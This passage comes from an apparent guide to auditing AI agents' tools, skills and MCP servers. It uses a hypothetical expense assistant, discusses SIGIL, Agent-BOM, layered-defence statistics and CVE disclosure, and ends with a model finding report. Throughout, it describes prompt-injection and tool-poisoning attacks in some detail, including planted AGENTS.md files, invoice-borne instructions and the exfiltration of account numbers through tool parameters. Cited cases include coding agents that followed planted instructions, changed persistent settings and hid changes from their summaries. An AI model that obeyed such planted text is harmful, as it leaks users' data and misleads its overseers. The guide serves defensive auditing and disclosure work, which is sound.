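| Hostile at submission | The vendor ships `convert_currency` with a request for bank details | Yes, if a reviewer recognizes the problem | Yes, if the resulting call breaks a rule |
| Changed after approval | An intruder edits the description | Yes, because the text no longer matches | Yes, if the resulting call breaks a rule |
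| Altered on the user's machine | Malware edits a skill file on the clerk's computer | Only if the host checks the file each time it loads it | Yes, unless the malware also alters the host |
| Harmful only in combination | `read_invoice` and `send_email` are safe alone but can leak data together | Rarely, because each tool passes its own review | Yes, if the rules cover where data may go |
| Hostile data from an honest tool | A supplier's invoice contains instructions to the model | No | Yes, if the resulting call breaks a rule |
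| Malicious server code | The currency server returns a false rate | Only if the company can inspect the code that runs | It limits what the server receives, not what the server does |
| Misuse of a permitted action | Planted text makes the agent email a supplier the wrong total | Only if the text is in a component that someone reviews | No |

A deployment needs runtime enforcement against hostile data because the tool that delivers the data may be genuine. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a test in which researchers put fake bug reports into a real error-tracking service. Coding agents read the reports and followed the instructions in them, and agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code. Checking the error tracker's publisher or signature would not have revealed the attack.

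Provenance checks are more useful than runtime enforcement when every call looks normal, as with `postmark-mcp`. For example, an edited description of a currency tool might include an instruction to overstate every total the assistant emails. The company's rules allow those emails and don't check the arithmetic, but comparing the description with its earlier version would reveal the new sentence.

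An attack can get past both layers if it arrives in data, or in code the company can't inspect, and needs only permitted calls. The currency server's false exchange rate is one example.

### What was audited and what later runs

An audit covers a component as it was on one day, but the agent may run something different later. *MCP-38* warns that a server can load its main code from elsewhere while it runs, just as some skills fetch outside instructions.

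Agents can also add components during a task. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 files that websites publish for AI models to read. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or internet domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages. Within an hour, a machine had run one and contacted their server. A review at set-up could not have covered that package because it did not exist yet.

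The host program can create a security gap even when every component is unchanged. In their audit of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's refusal doesn't help if the program reading its reply drops the refusal. A sandbox doesn't help either if the host looks for a tool outside it. The agent would be unsafe in these cases even though the model and the sandbox could each pass their own tests.

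*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by having the result of the provenance check determine how strict the runtime rules are. The host decides whether each skill counts as verified before it reads any outside content, and the agent can't change a loaded skill during the session without a person's approval. An unverified skill may run, but a person must approve each irreversible action.

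### SIGIL: from review to loading

SIGIL, the system by Shen and colleagues that checks skills against their audited records, works as follows:

1. A developer submits a skill with a permission manifest, which lists its tools, the data it needs and limits on its behaviour. SIGIL computes an identifier by hashing the content together with the developer's identity, the previous version and the time. If the content changes, so does the identifier.
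2. At least five auditors examine the skill, using methods of their choice. Each puts down a deposit and votes "safe" or "unsafe", or abstains.
3. SIGIL weights the votes by the auditors' reputations and approves the skill if "safe" receives at least 60% of the weight, leaving out abstentions. Auditors who vote against the outcome lose money. Those who approve a skill that later proves malicious also lose reputation.
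4. A tamper-evident registry, which nobody can alter without leaving evidence, stores the skill or its hash, the manifest, the audit report and the version history. Every update needs a new audit.
5. When the agent requests the skill, a loader retrieves the record, verifies the content and compares the manifest with the user's permissions. The model can choose a skill but can't skip these checks.

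The loader also limits combinations of skills. If T₁ to Tₙ are the sets of tools that *n* loaded skills declare, the tools allowed by default are those in every set:

T = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ

Suppose the expense assistant loads a conversion skill that declares `read_invoice` and `convert_currency`, and a reminder skill that declares `read_invoice` and `send_email`. Only `read_invoice` is in both sets, so the other two tools need the clerk's explicit authorization. This prevents a malicious conversion skill from using the reminder skill's email access without the clerk's approval. But benign skills with different jobs may share few tools, so the clerk could have to approve most useful actions.

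Shen and colleagues collected 1,079 real skills, of which they labelled 779 malicious and 300 harmless. They used parts of this collection to test particular attacks:

| Attack | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, open or disguised | 93 malicious skills | 97.6% accuracy |
| Change after approval | 250 altered versions of 50 harmless skills, submitted as updates | The review rejected 95.1% |
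| Alteration on the user's machine | The same 250 altered versions | The loader blocked 100% |
| Harmful combinations | 33 malicious skills | SIGIL mitigated 90.2% |
| Dishonest auditors | Simulated votes with 20% to 40% of auditors malicious | Accuracy improved as dishonest auditors lost influence |

The 100% result is the most dependable because a changed file has a different hash, so nobody has to judge whether the change is harmful. The 95.1% result measures how well the review recognizes a bad update that someone openly submits. A silent replacement would instead have to get past the registry's record and the loader's checks.

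The other percentages (97.6%, 95.1% and 90.2%) need some caution because none corresponds to a whole number of cases. They may be averages over several runs. The paper also mentions only one missed case among the 33 harmful combinations, but that would give 97.0%, not 90.2%.

On the full collection, the review missed 1.5% of malicious skills and wrongly rejected 4.5% of harmless ones. These figures come from a fixed committee of six automated methods with equal votes. Shen and colleagues caution that the figures don't estimate the accuracy of a real committee whose members choose their own methods. Scanners had also helped to select and label the skills, which could bias the results in favour of the scanners on the committee.

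Malicious skills made up 72% of the collection, compared with the roughly 2% that scans found on ClawHub. If 20 skills in a catalogue of 1,000 were malicious, a review with the same error rates would probably catch nearly all of them but would also reject about 44 harmless skills. Most rejections would be mistakes, and someone would have to handle the appeals.

Loading a skill took 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds on average, which a clerk would hardly notice. The time depended on the database or blockchain that held the registry, and nearly all of it was spent fetching the record. The local checks took less than half a millisecond.

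SIGIL's guarantees hold only if honest auditors have most of the voting weight, the registry reveals any alteration, and no attacker can replace the loader. Shen and colleagues build the loader into the AI provider's service and make it the only way to load a skill. If the expense assistant could also read skills directly from a folder, an altered file there would bypass the check.

### Why a check at loading is not enough

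SIGIL's loader finishes its work when the skill enters the model's context. It gives the model a list of permitted tools, but Shen and colleagues assume that the model may obey planted instructions, so the host has to check each later call against the list. Shen and colleagues present SIGIL as a complement to runtime defences such as Progent and don't claim that it stops skills from causing harm through shared text or tool outputs.

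Runtime controls have the opposite gap. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) tested two controllers that check the caller, the resource and the user's permission before each call. Both blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. A weaker set-up, with connection checks and an operator who approved every prompt, let 11 of the attacks succeed.

But Liu assumes that each connector, the code that links a tool to the host, accurately declares which permissions it needs and which resource it will open. A malicious connector could declare one file and read another. Liu's controllers don't defend against this, so someone has to review the connector before the company installs it.

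Liu also found that, after an authorized read, an agent could get private text past the controller by copying it into an ordinary argument of a permitted call, even where the controller would have blocked an explicit transfer of the same data. In the expense assistant, this could happen if the currency tool had an approved free-text field for notes. A reviewer could question why a converter needs such a field and remove it before the agent runs.

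### Linking the two sets of records

Suppose the company has a record of which currency description a reviewer approved and a log of the call that sent an account number to the vendor. An investigator would still need to find out which description the model received before that call.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that makes this connection, called Agent-BOM (Agent Bill of Materials). It is a graph with two layers. One lists the agent's components, including its models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other records what happens during a run, from inputs and goals to decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which memory the model read and which tool it then called.

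An investigator starts with a suspicious item and traces it back to its source, then forward to its effects. Finally, the investigator checks conditions such as whether the source was trustworthy and whether the user confirmed the action. For the poisoned conversion, the path would run from the edited description to the model's decision, then to the `convert_currency` call and the account number that left the company.

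The researchers tested Agent-BOM on OpenClaw with four attack scenarios that together covered all ten risks in OWASP's agentic list. In one, a supposed weather skill also read private files and sent them to an outside address. Agent-BOM's graph linked the installed skill to the call that ran it and to the stolen data. These prepared scenarios show that the method can reconstruct an attack, but they don't measure how often it would miss one.

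Agent-BOM does not block anything, and it needs complete records that no attacker has altered, which existing tools may not supply. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), an account of agents in regulated finance, found that calls to MCP tools built without audits in mind carried no case number or session details. The expense assistant's host could start by giving each run an identifier and logging, with every call, the hashes of all the tool descriptions in the model's context, since any of them might have influenced the call.

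### How much protection a second layer adds

Suppose that admission checks miss 5% of hostile tools and runtime enforcement fails against 10%. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(admission misses) × P(enforcement fails, given that admission missed)

The last term is the failure rate among the tools that got past admission, which may differ from the overall 10%. The following table shows how much this difference matters for 1,000 hostile tools, of which admission misses 50.

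| Enforcement's failure rate on those 50 tools | Tools that get past both layers | Share of all hostile tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, if the failures are independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| 40%, if they partly overlap | 20 | 2% |
| 100%, if enforcement fails on every tool that admission missed | 50 | 5% |

Enforcement fails against 100 of the 1,000 tools in every row. In the last row, it adds no protection against the tools that admission missed.

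The two layers are likely to fail on the same attacks if both use the same model as a judge. Wording that leads the model to judge a tool description harmless may also lead it to judge the resulting call harmless. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more closely related when the models shared a developer or basic design, and also when they were individually accurate.

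Using another vendor's model may not solve the problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which two models from different vendors usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It also found related errors among models that judge agents' actions.

Layers can fail together even without a shared model, because some attacks are harder for any defence to catch. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* attributes this point to Eckhardt and Lee's earlier research on independently written software. Suppose half of the hostile tools are easy to catch and half are hard:

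| Type of tool | Admission misses | Enforcement fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Hard | 9% | 18% | 1.62% |
| Average | 5% | 10% | 0.82% |

The layers fail independently within each type, but their average joint failure rate is 0.82%, higher than the 0.5% a company would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether the layers protecting agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance. The auditor shouldn't assume that they do, and can test this by running the attacks that pass admission against the enforcement layer.

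The auditor should also test the layers together, because combining them can change how they behave. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its rules. When each defence ran separately, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one defence, but the assembled system refused 83%. Those numbers don't apply to tool calls, but they show that separate tests can underestimate how often layered defences refuse harmless requests.

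For the expense assistant, the hash comparison and the currency policy are a promising pair because neither uses a model that a persuasive description could fool. But one human mistake could still defeat both. If the vendor's schema had contained `reference` from the start and a reviewer had accepted it, the stored baseline would include that field, and a policy copied from the schema would allow it. The company could reduce this risk by having a second person write the policy based on what the clerk needs to convert an amount.

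### A file that no admission check covered

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes an attack on one of the company's customers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found a planted `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions for a project. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

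Nobody knew how the file had got onto the customer's computer. The researchers showed that such a file can arrive without the user's approval, but that doesn't establish how this one arrived.

The file acted much like a skill, but it had no registry entry, identified publisher or review. A system such as SIGIL would have protected the customer only if Codex had no other way to load instructions. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex follows these files only in trusted folders, and that Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. As with the MCPoison flaw in Cursor, the approval did not cover the contents.

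In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, usually with a harmless stand-in for the real package. A different attack written for Claude Code worked about half the time. In the Codex attack, the agent also changed computer-wide settings, so later sessions in other projects would run the attacker's command too. Removing the planted file might not undo that change, so an investigator would also need to compare the settings with a trusted copy.

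The attack shows that a control at the moment of action is valuable but has a weakness if it relies on known threats. Forever's software recognized a package from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Before the campaign was discovered, a list of known malicious packages would not have stopped the package. Requiring approval before the agent installs any package or changes its own settings would not depend on recognizing the attacker.

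Scanning the instruction file may not be enough either. Google Cloud describes a coding project with a malicious task file that security engines missed for several days after someone submitted it to the scanning service VirusTotal.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. But they could change the design so that the agent shows the user each new or changed instruction file and waits for approval, much as Cursor now does for changed MCP settings. Users might approve a dull-looking file without reading it, so the limits on installing packages would still matter.

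Forever sells protection against such attacks, and it is hard to tell from its figures how common the danger is. It reports in one passage that half of the companies it measured had employees running coding agents, and in another that about half of its customers ran one inside the Downloads folder, which is a much narrower group. The documented attack is better evidence than either figure.

### When one layer may be enough

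A company that builds all its own tools still needs provenance checks, because those tools probably use outside libraries. If it replaced the currency vendor with its own converter, it would know the author and control the server, but a library the converter uses could still be compromised. NVIDIA describes an attack in which a compromised library plants an `AGENTS.md` file that makes Codex slow down the developer's program and hide the change from its summary.

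OpenAI concluded that this attack does not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. That assessment of severity is reasonable because such a library can already run harmful code, which is also a reason to check the libraries. The company could skip most checks on the publisher of its own converter, but it should still pin outside code and compare the installed version with the one it reviewed.

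In-house tools don't remove the need for runtime enforcement either. The company's `read_invoice` tool isn't malicious, but suppliers write the invoices it reads. An instruction in an invoice could lead the agent to email another supplier's bank details to a stranger.

A single layer is easier to justify for an isolated, read-only agent. Suppose an agent can read one folder of invoices and show totals on the clerk's screen, but has no network access and can't change any files. That isolation is itself runtime enforcement, and it prevents the agent from sending data out even if a poisoned description tells it to. Provenance checks would add little protection against data theft.

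Data can leave the company even if every tool is read-only. A currency lookup only reads an exchange rate, but the request can carry an account number to the vendor. To keep the invoices inside the company, the model would also have to run on the company's own computers, since a hosted model would receive the invoices.

A fully isolated agent can still give a wrong answer if someone has altered one of its tools. If the agent only summarizes published documents and people can easily correct its mistakes, a company may reasonably decide that isolation is enough. But if a clerk pays suppliers according to the agent's totals, the company also needs to check that the tool calculating them is the one it reviewed.

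## What belongs in the report, and who should receive it?

The people who will repair the expense assistant did not watch the auditor's tests, so a written finding has to show them what went wrong and what to change. It also needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test after the repair.

### The fields of a finding

| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Name, source and version, plus a hash and capture date for text from a remote server | A remote server can change while its version number stays the same |
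| Host and model | Exact versions, standing instructions and approval settings | Another model may ignore the text that fooled this one |
| Entry point | The field or file where the hostile text entered | A model may resist planted text in one place and follow it in another |
| Permissions | What each credential opens | This limits how much harm the attack can do |
| Evidence | Recorded calls, the definition of success, successes out of total runs, and control runs | Others can check the claim and see how often the attack works |
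| Classification | Attack, weakness, impact and failed control | A single label may point to the wrong repair |
| Score | The number, the method's version and all the inputs | One flaw can be Medium in one version and High in the next |
| Layer | Whether the failed control was a provenance check or runtime enforcement | The company learns which kind of control to build |
| Fix and owner | One repair and one responsible team | Two teams may each wait for the other |
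| Retest | The procedure and the pass mark, written before the repair | The team can't choose an easier test afterwards |
| Remaining risk | What an attacker could still do after the fix | Somebody has to decide whether to accept it |

The record should still be short. The CVE Program (2026) reports in its notes from a July forum on AI-enabled discovery that open-source maintainers are struggling with long AI-generated reports, duplicates and false alarms. Speakers asked for the minimum detail needed to reproduce a flaw, along with a working demonstration, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch. The auditor can keep the finding to a page or two and attach the recorded runs. The recordings should contain only fake bank details, since many people will see the report.

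### What SARIF can carry

The standards body OASIS maintains SARIF, a standard format for scan results. A SARIF file names the scanner, its version and its rules, then lists the results. Each result can include a message, a severity level, a file and line number, the path that data took through the code, related CWE entries and a suggested fix. A result can also have a fingerprint, which lets other programs recognize the same alert in a later scan.

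This works well for a flaw such as SQL injection in `list_invoices`. The scanner can point to the line that builds the query and show how the supplier's name reached it. SARIF can also mark a result as needing human review, which suits a candidate finding.

An attack that works in 12 of 20 runs is harder to represent. SARIF has a field for how many times a scanner observed a result, but no standard fields for the number of attempts, the model's temperature, or the host's approval settings. An auditor can add these as custom properties, but other programs may ignore them.

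Comparing scans can also mislead. SARIF can mark a result as "absent" if it appeared in an earlier scan but not in the latest one. For ordinary code, that often means somebody fixed the flaw. But an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would be absent from 40% of single-run tests even if nobody fixed anything. The auditor should therefore use SARIF for scanner alerts, keep the repeated runs in the finding record, and add the record's number to the SARIF file as a custom property.

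### The finished report

The company's totals count the theft of bank details as one case. The auditor splits the case into two linked findings so that each has its own owner and retest. All details and results below are invented.

**Case EA: Suppliers' bank details can leave through the currency tool**

Text planted in the description of `convert_currency` led the expense assistant to send a supplier's account number to the currency server in 12 of 20 runs. This happened because the host accepted a changed description without review and did not limit what the tool's parameters could carry. The case stays open until the fixes for both faults pass their retests.

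The auditor planted the text on a test server and found no evidence of an attack on the live assistant. But the host kept no copy of the approved description, so nobody can confirm that the live description is unchanged. The company should search its log of past `convert_currency` calls for account numbers.

| Shared details | Record |
|---|---|
| Tested | 1 December 2026, on a copy of the assistant with fake invoices |
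| Component | `convert_currency` from the outside vendor's server; both versions of the entry and their SHA-256 hashes attached |
| Host and model | Host 3.4.1; exact model version, temperature and standing instructions attached; "always allow" on |
| Permissions | Read every supplier invoice, call the currency server, email any address |
| Impact | Disclosure of suppliers' bank details |
| Score for each finding | AIVSS v0.8: 8.7 (High). Inputs: CVSS v4.0 base score 6.0, with metric values attached; factor sum 7.0; threat 0.97; mitigation 1.00 |

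| Field | EA-1: Changed description accepted without review | EA-2: Invoice data can leave through an unrestricted parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Validated | Validated |
| Entry point | Description and schema of `convert_currency` | Any text the model reads; tested in the description and in an invoice |
| Evidence | The host passed the edited entry to the model in 20 of 20 runs. The account number reached the test server in 12 (95% interval 39% to 78%), and in 0 of 20 with the original entry. | The same 12 of 20. With the original entry, an instruction in a fake invoice put the number in the `date` field in 3 of 20 runs (5% to 36%). |
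| Attack | Tool poisoning through a rug pull (MCP03 beta, ASI04, AML.T0051) | Planted text that misuses legitimate tools (ASI01, ASI02, AML.T0051) |
| Weakness | The host accepts new third-party text without checking it (closest entry: CWE-829) | The host does not check whether an account number may go to the vendor (CWE-862) |
| Failed control | Provenance check: comparison with reviewed text, missing | Runtime enforcement: rule on arguments, missing |
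| Fix | Compare every entry with the reviewed copy, and disable the tool if they differ | Allow only an amount and two listed currency codes, and block all other calls |
| Owner | Staff who approve servers | Developers of the host |
| Retest | Change each part of the entry in turn. The host must withhold every change from the model and alert a reviewer. | Turn off the EA-1 check, replay the 15 leaking calls and repeat both attacks 20 times. No account number may arrive, and the log must show blocked attempts. |
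| Remaining risk | A reviewer may approve a harmful change, and the server's code can change without its description | The server may return a false rate, the model may split a number across several amounts, and the rule does not cover email |

The auditor also tested a false rule about email recipients. One wording failed in all 20 runs (success rate interval 0% to 16%), so the false rule remains a candidate finding.

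### Why closing one finding leaves the other open

Suppose the approval staff finish their repair first. The host now detects the edited description and withholds it, so the attack that worked in 12 of 20 runs stops working. The case is not over, although a manager might reasonably think so. The instruction in the fake invoice doesn't change a description, so the new check can't detect it. The account number could still leave through `date`, so the score for EA-2 should stay at 8.7.

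Closing only EA-2 would keep account numbers out of the currency tool's extra fields. But the currency policy would not stop a changed description from leading the model to overstate the totals it emails.

The retests differ because the controls work differently. Comparing hashes gives the same answer every time, so one trial for each part of the entry is enough to close EA-1. This retest doesn't need the model, as long as the auditor can see what text the host would have sent.

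For EA-2, the auditor has to turn off the description check in the test copy. Otherwise, the host would withhold the poisoned text and the rule on arguments would never be tested against that attack. Replaying the recorded calls shows whether the rule blocks them, while the new runs show whether the model finds another way to send the number. The auditor should also make some ordinary conversions, which the host should allow, and deliberately crash the checking program to confirm that the host blocks calls while it is down.

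The pass mark requires blocked attempts in the log because a run where the model never tries to send the number does not test the rule. At a 60% success rate, the chance of 20 runs with no attempts is 0.4^20, or about one in 91 million. If that happened, the auditor should suspect that something else had changed, such as the model version. Both repairs then need a final test with everything turned on.

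### The one-line version

Many audit reports would reduce this case to one line: "Prompt injection, high." The line is true, but a developer might respond by adding a filter for suspicious phrases and leave both faults in place. The line omits the scoring method behind "high," and under CVSS alone the case is Medium. Somebody might close the entry after a single failed retry. The line also gives the company no reason to search its old logs.

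### Whom to tell, and when

| Recipient | When to tell them | In the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's author | The tool has a flaw, or somebody has tampered with it | Not about the tests, since the auditor planted the text; immediately if the live description contains such text |
| Host's vendor | The host would fail in the same way for other customers | The company's own developers already have the findings; the vendor of a purchased host would need both |
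| Registry or marketplace | Other people could install the same harmful component | Only if a registry lists the server and the live version is hostile |
| Model developer | The model reliably follows text that its training should make it resist | Optional, with the recorded runs attached |
| Protocol's maintainers | The specification or an official software kit has a flaw | Not needed, because both repairs belong in the host |

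The auditor should normally tell the supplier privately and agree on a publication date, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a fix exists. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published on 15 July by US, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, advises suppliers to publish a policy explaining how to report flaws, so an auditor can look for that policy first. For a flaw in Model Context Protocol or its official software kits, the maintainers ask for a private report through GitHub on the affected project. Those who receive the report then check whether the other kits share the flaw.

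If a tool's author may be the attacker, the auditor should save the evidence and alert the registry before writing to the author. The developer of `postmark-mcp` deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies stayed on users' computers. If attackers are already using a flaw, affected users may need a warning before a fix is ready.

Model developers tend to handle these reports separately from software flaws. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on CVE IDs and sends them to other channels. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the same division more generally. This division makes sense for the expense assistant because the host's developers can block an account number with a rule, while the model's developer can only make the model less likely to send one.

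### How a flaw gets a CVE ID

The CVE Program authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign IDs. Many are suppliers that assign IDs for their own products. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, sets out this process:

1. The finder asks the CNA whose area best fits the flaw, which is often the supplier.
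2. That CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. It may not refuse an ID solely because the product uses AI.
3. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides. If it finds a vulnerability, it has another CNA assign the ID.
4. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA sees no vulnerability, the finder can open a dispute.
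5. After disclosing a flaw under an ID it has assigned, a CNA has 72 hours to publish the record.

CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, so the expense assistant's host would not get one if it had been built only for this company. If the company had bought the host, EA-1 and EA-2 could receive separate IDs, because the vendor could fix either one without fixing the other. The clerk's choice of "always allow" would probably not count as a vulnerability, since CNAs should exclude well-documented changes that an authorized user makes to the default settings.

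A reworded instruction that gets past a detector does not usually qualify for a CVE ID, because the CVE Program treats some detection methods as inherently imperfect and looks for a more specific flaw than the bypass itself. CVE Numbering Authorities may assign an ID when someone has modified a product to make it malicious, but never for general-purpose malicious code. A poisoned tool may therefore need a different kind of record, such as the malicious-package entry that OSV created for `postmark-mcp`.

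The CVE Program has taken some time to settle how these rules apply to AI. In January 2025, its AI working group surveyed members about which flaws should get IDs, and the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". According to the CVE Program's February *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group published a blog post on the subject on 18 February and asked for comments. It was also working with the group that revises CWE's entries for AI, because new weakness types could help with unclear cases.

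By October the working group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI, covering prompt injection and other flaws. The CVE Program's October *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models. The Board asked for a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, the same distinction that makes agent findings hard to label.

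The CVE Program's later *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. It requires reproducible evidence, human validation and notice to the supplier before publication. Participants should not assign a CVE ID if an attack needs an unsupported set-up or has no meaningful relevance to real use. The pilot also recommends recording the configuration and permissions an attack needs. An auditor could apply the same standards to an agent.

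A CVE record still describes only one vulnerability. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for records that show how flaws combine into an attack. Until CVE records do this, the auditor has to explain how EA-1 and EA-2 are connected in the text of each record.

### Why hosted agents may have no public record

When a supplier runs an agent on its own servers, it can fix the agent for every customer at once without anyone installing an update. This removes one of the main reasons for a public ID. OpenAI generally assigns IDs for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its servers. It also doesn't assign them for misconfigurations or for fixes that only add another layer of defence.

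The CVE Program allows records for hosted products and has a tag for them. It recommends an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people outside the supplier need to act or assess their risk. Google and Microsoft go further than OpenAI by publishing records for some cloud flaws that customers can do nothing about. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) call these records "no-action CVEs".

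Customers may have good reason to want such a record even after a flaw is fixed. If the expense assistant were a hosted service, a silent fix would stop future leaks, but the company wouldn't know to check whether past calls had sent out its suppliers' account numbers. The absence of a CVE ID is therefore weak evidence that a hosted agent has had no serious flaws. The auditor should record the date of each test and the agent supplier's response, and repeat the test later.

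### The dispute over MCP's local transport

Sometimes a supplier agrees with the auditor about what its software does but denies that this is a flaw. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described such a case in stdio, MCP's transport for local servers. The host starts a local server with a command from its settings, and the official software kits pass that command to the operating system. ARMO, another security company, explains that the kits do not check whether the command starts an MCP server. A malicious command therefore runs even if it then returns an error.

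OX calls this a critical vulnerability in MCP's design. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and found four ways for outsiders to influence the command, including planted text and forms in web interfaces. In the coding tool Windsurf, planted text caused a command to run without any action by the user. OX wants the official kits to allow only listed commands, or only those declared in a manifest, so that every product built on them gets the protection.

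Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected", according to OX. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes a longer reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". A copy of VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic said only "expected" on the record and issued no public statement of its own. An auditor should therefore attribute the longer quotation to the blog.

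OX showed that the danger is real in particular products. Its table has ten rows of vulnerabilities but only nine distinct IDs, because two products share one. Three of the ten products had patches when OX published. The figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimate, and OX counted just over 7,000 that were publicly accessible.

Whether MCP itself has a vulnerability is harder to decide. Under the current CVE rules, if developers can use a feature securely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own ID; otherwise, the design gets a single ID. OX itself advises developers to block outside input from reaching the command, or to let it select only from trusted commands set in advance. Since that is a secure way to use stdio, separate IDs for the affected products fit the rule better than one for MCP.

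OX still has a good argument about the design. If many developers make the same dangerous mistake, the official kits could do more to prevent it. But a list of allowed commands might not be enough. OX's table includes a flaw in a product called Upsonic that let attackers bypass such a list by putting harmful arguments after a permitted command. This supports what VentureBeat describes as Anthropic's strongest objection, that filtering could break the transport or move the attack elsewhere.

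The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security policy excludes attacks between a client and a local server it has started, because both may run with the same privileges. This does not fully settle OX's cases, where an outsider influences which program the client starts. Anthropic is also no longer the only organization to ask about a change, since it donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

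An auditor can record such a disagreement without choosing a winner. Suppose the expense assistant's host starts the company's invoice server through stdio:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Disputed design risk; no validated finding in this deployment |
| Agreed behaviour | The software kit runs the configured command without checking that it starts an MCP server |
| OX's position | The default is unsafe, and the official kits should restrict commands |
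| Anthropic's position | The behaviour is expected, as reported by OX; a blog also quotes Anthropic as calling the design a secure default |
| Exposure here | Only an administrator can edit the settings file, and none of the agent's tools can write files |
| Local control | Keep the file read-only for the clerk's account and run the server in a sandbox |
| Score | None, because the auditor found no way for an outsider to change the command |
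| Reopen if | A form, tool or skill gains the ability to change the command, or the kit's behaviour changes |

If planted text could change the command, the auditor would have a validated finding against the host, regardless of who was right about MCP. The host's developers would have to fix it without waiting for a change to the protocol.

CVE records can also preserve a disagreement. A CNA can add a "disputed" tag but has to explain it, and the CVE Program (2022) required each side to document its reasons. At the October 2025 meeting, some Board members wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions on long-running disputes. Others preferred to leave both positions on the record so that users could judge them against their own systems. The second approach is more useful for an audit because the company can restrict its own settings file today, even if the argument about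 MCP is never settled.
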